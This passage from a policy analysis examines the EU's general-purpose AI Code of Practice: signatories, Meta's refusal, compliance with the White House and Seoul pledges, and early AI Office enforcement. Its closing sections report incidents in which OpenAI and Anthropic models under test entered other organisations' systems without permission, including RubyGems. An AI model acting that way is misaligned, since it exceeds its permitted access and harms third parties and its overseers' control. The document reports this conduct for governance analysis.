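Comparing firms before and after July 2025 would overstate the Code's effect, because it would include changes that the Seoul pledges had prompted, changes that state law required from January 2026, and changes that firms would have made anyway as their models became more dangerous. Downs and colleagues suggested projecting the earlier trend forward, but the trend here is barely two years old and other governments were already pushing it upwards. The comparison could also understate the Code's effect if firms adapted to the drafts before July or if state legislators borrowed from them.

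Comparing signatories with other firms does not settle the question. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored signatories 11.2 points higher on average, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens to their models after release. But firms that were already open probably found it easier to sign. The paper itself concluded that the Code was having minimal impact on corporate transparency, because the Code had appeared midway through the research and the Act's penalties did not yet apply. The index also measures public disclosure, while most of the information the Code asks for goes to the regulator.

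Even a perfect comparison of that kind would show only the effect of signing. The Code can also influence firms that rejected it. If a non-signatory adopted the Code's ten-day deadline to avoid an argument with the regulator, the Code would have changed that firm's behavior, but the comparison would make the Code look less effective.

The better evidence comes from duties that neither the earlier pledges nor SB 53 imposed: the forecasts, the standing access for evaluators and the reports to Brussels. If signatories now do these things and did not before, the Code and the Act are the most likely causes. Much of that evidence is confidential, however. The AI Office can check whether a firm's forecasts exist and whether its Model Report is complete, but outside researchers usually cannot, so the Code's effect is hardest for them to measure where it asks for the most.

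## Which firms signed, which refused, and why?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole Code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has publicly refused to sign. Apple, Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list of signatories.

### Who joined what

The table gives the date each firm joined or first appeared on an official list. "No" means the firm is not on the list.

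| Firm | White House | Seoul | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | August 2025 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | August 2025 |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | August 2025 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | August 2025 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | August 2025 |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | Refused, July 2025 |
| Mistral | No | May 2024 | August 2025 |
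| xAI | No | May 2024 | August 2025, one chapter |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | By February 2025 | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | May 2024 | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No |

The White House column combines three announcements. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists the first seven firms, and The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists the eight that followed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) adds Apple as the sixteenth. The Seoul column uses the UK government's list, which now has 20 names, and the Code column uses the European Commission's list as of September 2026.

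We can infer little about Mistral or the Chinese firms from a "No" in the White House column, because the administration gathered American companies. A "No" for the Code is more informative, since any provider of general-purpose models may sign, but it doesn't prove that a firm objected. A firm with no systemic-risk model on the EU market has little reason to sign the Safety and Security chapter, and it can stay off the list without announcing anything.

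Most firms that made the White House or Seoul pledges have not signed the full Code. Seven of the 16 White House firms have signed it: the five at the top of the table, plus Cohere and IBM. Of the 20 Seoul firms, eight have signed all of it and xAI has signed part. The Seoul firms that have not signed include Samsung and Naver from South Korea and both firms from the United Arab Emirates.

### The changing list

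The Code had 26 full signatories when the Commission announced the first list on 1 August 2025, and 21 in September 2026. Neither count includes xAI. Between those dates, eight firms left the list and three joined.

The eight are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Virtuo Turing and re-inventa. A copy of the August 2025 list on the Chinese legal site ciplawyer.cn (2025) has "Re-AuditIA" in place of re-inventa, so that firm may have changed its name. The newcomers are Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and AI Studio Delta. The list once had 28 names, but the European Commission had cut it to 21 by 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

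No public explanation for the departures has turned up. It seems more likely that the AI Office removed the eight companies from the list than that they chose to leave, because only providers of general-purpose models may sign and none of the eight is known for making one. This is a guess, and a small company might well have wanted to leave before enforcement started. Either way, the loss is minor, because no developer in the table has left the Code.

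### What the firms said

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code. In the post, which the French law firm UGGC Avocats reproduced, he wrote that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. He wrote that Meta shared their fear that overreach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe.

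The complaint about scope is partly justified. The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't include the Code's 20 business days for testing or its ten-day deadline for reporting a death. A firm may comply with the Act in some other way, but that option helps little if the regulator then judges the firm against the Code.

The complaint about uncertainty is weaker. Terms such as "state of the art" are uncertain, but a firm that does not sign the Code faces even vaguer duties and has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. Meta could see this disadvantage before it decided. The day before Kaplan's post, the European Commission had promised signatories "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). UGGC Avocats, writing that month, understood the Commission to have announced stricter controls for non-signatories.

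xAI divided the Code in two. In a post on X on 31 July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter, but it called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and described the copyright provisions as overreach. The choice is surprising if the aim was to avoid work. The safety chapter probably asked more of xAI than of almost any other leading developer, since its published policy had no oversight body. Its objection seems to have been to particular rules, and the copyright rules most of all.

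Google signed, although its complaint was close to Meta's. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, thought the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. But he was still concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI" (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*).

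Other signatories were more positive or said little. OpenAI announced the day after the Code was published that it intended to sign if the Code passed its official assessment. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters a week later that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had signed the "Stop the Clock" letter that Kaplan cited.

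Anthropic was the most enthusiastic about the Code. On 21 July 2025 it said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and noted that the Code's Frameworks built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A firm gives up little when it signs a text modelled partly on its own policy, while its rivals have to catch up. Anthropic's signature is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice, though its enthusiasm may still be sincere.

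A firm's statements about European regulation are a poor guide to whether it signed the code. Google and Mistral shared much of Meta's criticism, but both signed.

### Is Meta averse to binding terms?

Meta joined the voluntary White House and Seoul pledges but refused to sign the EU Code, which is backed by a statute. Its later decisions complicate the obvious explanation, that Meta makes promises only when nobody can enforce them.

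| Date | Arrangement | Law behind it? | Role for outsiders | Meta's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | No | No oversight | Joined |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | No | Governments may receive details | Joined |
| July 2025 | The Code | Yes | AI Office can investigate, Commission can fine | Refused |
| June 2026 | US federal model reviews | No | Government tests models | Had not agreed |
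| July 2026 | EU code on labelling AI content | Yes | Regulators can enforce the duty to label | Signed |
| September 2026 | White House accord | No | An external auditor | Signed |

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing Meta to take part. According to *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, Reuters' account of the story in The Straits Times, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May.

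Stanciuc (2026) cautions in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that the account of the government's emails rests on the newspaper's reporting. But Meta told Reuters, "we hope to sign the agreement soon", so it evidently had not signed yet.

The arrangement is not binding, so an aversion to binding terms cannot explain Meta's delay. Meta may have been wary of giving outsiders access to its models, or it may just have been slow. That same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models on national security grounds, as Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* reports. This gave developers a new reason to hesitate, since they might reasonably wonder what officials would do with the results of a voluntary review. Nothing on record shows that Meta thought this way, however.

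The labelling code is a better test because it has almost the same legal form as the Code that Meta refused. Both are voluntary and help firms meet binding duties under the Act. The labelling code covers the duty to mark and label AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), Meta's vice president of public policy for Europe, gave the company's reasons for signing in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. He presented the signature as a continuation of labelling work that Meta had announced in February 2024. He also warned against a growing array of labels that would overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers.

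So Meta will sign a code backed by the AI Act if the code covers something it already does. The Code on general-purpose models would have required it to change more. For example, reviewers who compared company policies in 2025 found no mention of audits in Meta's.

Meta signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The other signatories were Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", and Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) says the firms supervise themselves under it. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts its lack of legal force with the fines the same firms face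 in the EU. On the scale used here, it would probably score 1 for obligation and 1 for delegation, since an auditor would receive information but could not punish anyone.

Four of the accord's six signers had also signed at least part of the Code, so the accord was not just an alternative for firms that disliked the Code. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed all of the Code, did not sign the accord.

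Meta agreed to an external auditor, arguably a new step for the company, when no regulator could punish it for falling short. It also agreed to a code with legal backing when that code matched its existing work. It refused the only instrument that both demanded new practices and had a regulator behind it. This pattern is close to Raustiala's idea that states will accept demanding terms or binding ones but resist the combination. That idea fits Meta's record better than a plain aversion to binding terms does, but it does not explain the delay over federal reviews. With only six decisions to explain, another pattern that fits would also be easy to find.

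#### Other possible motives

Another possible explanation for Meta's refusal is that it published the weights of its main models in 2025, and some of the Code's measures suit such models badly. A developer cannot recall copies of a model that other people have downloaded. But Kaplan did not raise this point in his post, and Meta has since changed its strategy. It wants to keep its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. If open weights had been the main obstacle, Meta would now have less reason to stay out, yet TechCentral.ie still describes it as having refused.

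*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) discusses the lighter documentation duties for open models. This relief doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so it could never have helped Meta much with its strongest models.

Meta may also have refused because it distrusts the Commission after years of disputes with European regulators, though Google has had serious disputes with the Commission too, and it signed. Meta does accept some supervision in Europe. The head of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had committed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting for its Muse product. The scheme concerns privacy, so it shows little about how Meta would treat an inspector looking for severe risks.

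### Do deeper agreements attract fewer members?

Scholars of treaties have long suspected that an agreement can have many members or demanding terms, but not both. Suppose three developers are willing to test each new model for at most 60, 40 and 10 days respectively. If they must adopt one common standard, the least willing firm sets the limit, so an agreement among all three can require only 10 days from each, or 30 in total. Without that firm, the other two can agree on 40 days each, or 80 in total.

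Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that this result depends on the common standard. If each of the three firms can promise a different amount, they promise 60, 40 and 10 days, for a total of 110. Admitting the reluctant firm then adds ten days without reducing what the others promise.

Under the Seoul commitments, each firm sets its own risk thresholds, so a cautious developer can adopt strict ones without deterring a careless developer from signing. This may help explain why 20 firms from so many countries signed a pledge that includes a promise not to deploy dangerous models. But a careless firm's promise may commit it to very little, and the number of signatories doesn't show this.

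The Code mixes the two designs. Every signatory accepts the same deadlines for incident reports, but each firm writes its own risk tiers and can sign individual chapters. Signing by chapter proved useful with xAI, which took on the safety commitments without any change to the other signatories' copyright commitments. If the Code had been all or nothing, the Commission might have had to choose between losing xAI and weakening the copyright rules for every signatory.

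The drafters also made concessions that applied to everyone. The clearest is the weaker duty to publish, which the theory predicts when everyone must share one text. Brando Benifei, who helped to lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, said that "model providers obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). The concessions did not persuade Meta to sign, but they may have helped persuade Google, given Walker's comment about the final version.

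Whether membership counts support the trade-off depends on which firms are counted. Across all firms, 16 joined the White House commitments, 20 joined the Seoul commitments, and 21 signed the whole Code, while xAI signed part of it. The instrument with the most law behind it therefore has the most members. Among the 13 developers in the first table, however, eight joined the White House commitments, ten joined the Seoul commitments, and only six signed the whole Code.

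The smaller count is more informative, because the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to a signatory that has no systemic-risk model. Cohere has joined all three instruments despite having the lowest score in the 2025 assessment of Frameworks. If firms avoid agreements that would require them to change, Cohere should have been among the least likely to sign the Code. But if none of its models carries systemic risk, the Code's most demanding chapter does not yet apply to it.

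Nearly 200 organizations signed the labelling code, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026). That is about nine times as many as signed the Code, which is also voluntary and falls under the same Act. Wider eligibility could account for most of the difference. Organizations that only use generative AI systems can also sign the labelling code, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, and far more organizations use such systems than train general-purpose models. Of the five leading developers named above, all but Meta had also signed the Code.

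A refusal to sign also does less damage to the Code than it would to a treaty. A state that stays out of an emissions treaty can go on polluting, so negotiators have a strong reason to weaken the terms until it joins. Meta must still evaluate its systemic-risk models and report serious incidents, even though it refused to sign the Code. The AI Office loses Meta's agreement to fixed deadlines and a ready-made method of compliance, and has to spend time judging whatever Meta does instead.

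The drafters could therefore proceed without a firm or two, and they had less need to make concessions than treaty negotiators do. But they needed most of the leading developers to sign, because otherwise an AI safety team of 38 people would have had to assess each firm's methods separately, without a common text that the firms had accepted.

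## How well have firms kept the White House and Seoul pledges?

On the public record, firms have done about half of what they promised the White House, and 12 of the 20 firms that made the Seoul pledge have published a Framework. Neither pledge assigned anyone to track compliance, so the evidence comes from academics, campaigners and journalists.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 firms on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a passage of the text. One question was whether a firm "empowers" its trust and safety team. A firm earned the point if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

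Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of firm and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame it largely on the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of 30 points. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The first seven firms to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later.

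| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The average score for watermarking, the highest for any commitment, is inflated because half of the firms make no models that produce audio or images, and the rubric counted the promise as kept for them. The firms that do make such models averaged 84 percent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. The paper gives two figures for the security of model weights because it is inconsistent about one firm, Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the detailed results. Either way, at least ten of the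 16 firms scored zero on weight security.

Scores also varied widely within a single commitment. All 16 firms reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every kind of risk the text lists. They were also the only firms credited with sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

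The study's main limit is that it could score only what firms made public. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting promised disclosure, so a firm that guarded its weights well but didn't say so would score zero on protecting them. Firms have good reason to keep some security details secret, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each disclosed some of their arrangements, so the others could probably have said more. Some of the firms that scored zero mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

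The scores could be too generous in other places. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the firm also did something that contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

Firms also interpret the pledges in their own favor. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers gave it no credit for this under that commitment, because they required firms to share something they had not made public. Both interpretations are defensible, and nobody has the authority to decide between them.

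### The Seoul Frameworks

The Seoul firms had promised to publish their Frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, publicly tracked the results. Of the 16 original firms, six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) gave no firm a grade higher than Anthropic's B-minus and gave six firms an F. It counted Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten that had missed part of the promise.

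These figures suggest that about ten of the original 16 firms had published at least a draft by the deadline. Little has changed since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, now has 12 Frameworks. An earlier version had 11, with xAI's still marked as a draft and nothing from Nvidia. The six signatories with no Framework on the newer list are 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM has only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

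Mistral is absent, though it has since signed the whole Code. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must now give the AI Office a Framework, but it may not have to publish even a summary.

The Seoul signatories promised not only to publish a Framework but also to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that, as of December 2025, nine of the 12 Frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a firm from the United Arab Emirates. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the central promise into their policies, and one of the six has since changed its policy.

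### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card with the release. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the omission broke Google's promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models.

According to TIME, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the model went into production. Google said it had already run safety tests, but it had also just made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

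A short model card appeared 22 days after the release. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timeline and name its outside testers.

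Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It also disclosed to TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it, and that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed.

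The White House and Seoul pledges both commit firms to public reporting but set no deadline, so Google can argue that its late report broke neither. The criticism about outside testers is also hard to prove, because the Seoul firms agreed to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", and did not clearly agree to name them. The "experimental" label is the weakest part of Google's defense, because a firm that can call a model experimental while offering it to everyone can postpone its report for as long as it likes.

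The same facts would be easier to judge under the Code. If a signatory put a model on the EU market on 25 March, its full Model Report would be due by mid-April even with the longest extension. If it finished compiling its evaluation results on 28 April, they would be late. But the report would go to the AI Office, so the British parliamentarians might never see the results.

Other firms faced similar complaints. According to Nolan, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI published its report on the Deep Research tool 22 days after release. xAI had published no report for Grok 4 by late August, more than a month after releasing it.

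### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A firm can also change a promise openly. Anthropic published the first Framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

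Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the fixed trigger with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside review of those reports. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

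Competition was a large part of the reasoning. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. On this view, if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would take the lead and nobody would be safer.

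The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and treats the change as a question of trust. People may have relied on that promise in deciding to work for Anthropic or to support lighter regulation. If the company can withdraw a promise when it becomes hard to keep, they have less reason to believe the next one.

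Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so its argument about unilateral commitments counts as much against making the promise as against keeping it. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, more or less accepts this. He thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. However, an outsider can hardly ever show that a firm has broken an aspirational goal.

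The Seoul text lets firms change their approaches if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did. The change is harder to reconcile with the separate Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the firm cannot keep below its thresholds, because that promise has no exception for competition. Nobody had to approve the new policy, and Anthropic has continued to revise it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

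### Did the pledges ask for much?

Downs and colleagues warned that a high rate of compliance may show only that an agreement required little. Several results fit their argument. Every firm kept the promise to report what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues describe as "clearly incentivized by market forces". A developer that wants customers will advertise its model's abilities anyway. All 16 firms also got the point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Far fewer firms published safety evaluations, which can embarrass them.

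The early signatories scored higher than the later ones. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better.

Anthropic's change of policy is the kind of problem their enforcement model predicts, since a pause could cost a leading developer a lot of revenue and the pledges carry no penalties. There was no shared pause, so Anthropic's rivals could not threaten to abandon one in return.

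Firms' average score of 53 percent is much lower than we would expect if they had joined only the pledges they could keep easily, even allowing for what they did in private. Many of the promises they left unkept would have been easy to keep. A large software company can easily offer a reward for reporting flaws in its AI systems, and has every reason to advertise it, yet eight of the 16 firms scored zero on that commitment. No firm got the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI. Six Seoul signatories have not published a Framework at all, although even a vague document of a few pages would have gone some way toward keeping the promise. Google says it had already run its safety tests when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

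The enforcement model can also explain these failures. If nobody punishes a breach, even a small burden or distraction is enough to cause one. For the promises that took little effort to keep, the managerial school's explanation seems at least as good, because the texts were vague, some firms had few staff to spare, and nobody reminded them. A standard reporting form and an official who sends reminders might have prevented many of these failures without fines.

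The Seoul pledge also seems to have changed what some firms did, although it was unenforced. Anthropic and OpenAI had published Frameworks before the Seoul summit, but most of the other firms had not. Meta published its Framework on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft on 8 February, according to a copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Both dates fall in the week before the deadline, which suggests that the pledge prompted the firms to publish. But writing a policy is much easier than obeying one that stops a launch, so the timing doesn't show that the pledge had a large effect on firms' behaviour.

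None of these scores directly measures depth, because a firm gets the same credit for a new practice as for an old one. Wang and colleagues recommend that firms report what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after making a pledge, partly to show whether they had changed anything. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. To show depth, a page like that would need to identify which actions the firm would have taken anyway.

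## What has AI Office oversight changed in practice?

The AI Office has clearly changed what leading developers tell a regulator, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how they build and test their models. By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, it had put formal questions to more than 30 firms and received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had not announced formal proceedings or fines against any provider of a general-purpose model.

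### The year before enforcement

During the year when the Commission could not yet fine providers, the AI Office planned to help them comply, particularly those that followed the Code, according to EUbusiness. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative.

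The Commission had also planned to rely on warnings from outside experts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the AI Office would act on alerts from the scientific panel while it lacked its full powers. But the Commission announced the panel's appointment only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for about ten of the twelve months there was apparently no panel to raise an alert.

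The AI Office did some of the groundwork. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, with guidance on what to include. The Signatory Taskforce began meeting in January 2026, and by July the Office was telling firms when they could use marginal-risk clauses.

Access to models depended on the firms' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI was offering the Commission access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, KFGO reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that access would become mandatory in August where necessary, according to Agence Europe. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But American export control orders delayed the EU's testing of Mythos for months, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.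 An EU official acknowledged that this could happen again. The Act lets the Commission demand a model from its provider, but the Commission cannot make the US government allow the export.

### What signatories published and filed

Signatories send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell how many arrived that year or how good they were. Most of the public evidence comes from firms' own descriptions, such as OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before enforcement began.

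OpenAI wrote that it tests models extensively before release, publishes "system cards" with major releases and brings outside experts into its testing. It also described two governance documents. The Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, dates from 2023. The Frontier Governance Framework builds on that policy and explains how OpenAI's safety and security practices align with new legal requirements, including the Code.

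This is only modest evidence that the Code changed anything, because OpenAI says it has followed most of these practices for years. The second framework is more likely to be a response to the Code and similar laws, but a firm can write a document that matches its existing practices to a new rule without changing them. OpenAI's post does not go through the Code's commitments one by one, or explain how the company gives evaluators access to the least-safeguarded versions of its models. The post describes OpenAI's help to defenders in a section on cybersecurity, but does not mention that OpenAI's own models had recently broken into another company.

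### The first requests for information

The main steps since enforcement began are:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | First requests for information |
| September | Commission confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report on one incident, and that it filed one on another |
| 9 October | Scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
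| 6 November | Specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents |
| 24 November | Commission receives the two firms' replies |
| Early December | Press reports that formal proceedings are planned |

Sources disagree about the date of the first requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler gives 24 August, which is consistent with Borak's report.

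He also reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", though this title probably did not make a reply optional. In some EU procedures, a firm may decline to answer a simple request, but the regulator can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes this rule for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. For general-purpose models, it lists ignoring a request as a ground for a fine, in line with Article 101 of the Act.

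The requests fell into two sets. The first went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The second covered how firms comply with EU copyright law and included an instruction to supply detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq counts more than 30 recipients in the second set, but Borak gives the same figure for both sets combined, so the size of the first set is unclear.

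*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who called the requests for training-data summaries "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act. The requests still cover practices that outsiders could not examine. For example, the Code gives evaluators a right of access, and the AI Office can now ask each signatory who has used that right.

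#### Were non-signatories treated differently?

Nothing public suggests that the AI Office singled out firms that had refused to sign the Code. The firms that received the copyright questions had all failed to publish a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal compliance talks with the Office. Signatories were more likely to have had such talks, since many of them meet the Office in the Taskforce. Signing may therefore have indirectly helped some firms avoid the questions.

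The Commission had warned non-signatories to expect more requests, but the two firms known to have received the most pointed questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed the whole Code. Meta has not signed, and Borak lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms whose models had been involved in hacking incidents. Yet Virkkunen named only the other two when she announced further questions in November. The AI Office may have questioned Meta privately, but on the public record a firm's incidents have mattered more than whether it signed.

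### What each instrument required after the incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models being tested had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's entered those of three organizations. Both firms had joined the Code and the White House and Seoul pledges, so the same events show what each of the three required.

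| Instrument | What it required after the incidents |
| --- | --- |
| White House commitments | No incident report; information sharing through an industry forum |
| Seoul commitments | No incident report; a check against the firm's own risk thresholds; details to the home government "as appropriate" |
| Code | A first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, follow-up reports, a new risk assessment, and more safeguards if the risk is no longer acceptable |
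| The Act | A report of any serious incident without undue delay, with a possible fine |

The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds the firm's thresholds could in principle have required more than a report. An AI system that breaks out of a test is at least some evidence that the firm cannot keep the risk within its limits. But the firm itself would decide whether it could, and no one could require it to publish its reasoning.

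Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though the EU AI Act might. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told the magazine that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover them. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for disclosing incidents, but Johnston wanted a law that applied to every company.

### Did the firms report?

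A Commission official said on 31 July that the two firms had told the Commission about the July incidents before they told the public, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official added that the firms would supply more information and left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". The Commission's power to fine began two days later, which may have encouraged the firms to be forthcoming. They might also have briefed the Commission out of ordinary prudence, knowing that the news would soon be public.

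Two earlier incidents suggest that reporting was less reliable when an incident was not already public. In May, OpenAI systems infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI did not confirm its role until September, when it said the systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

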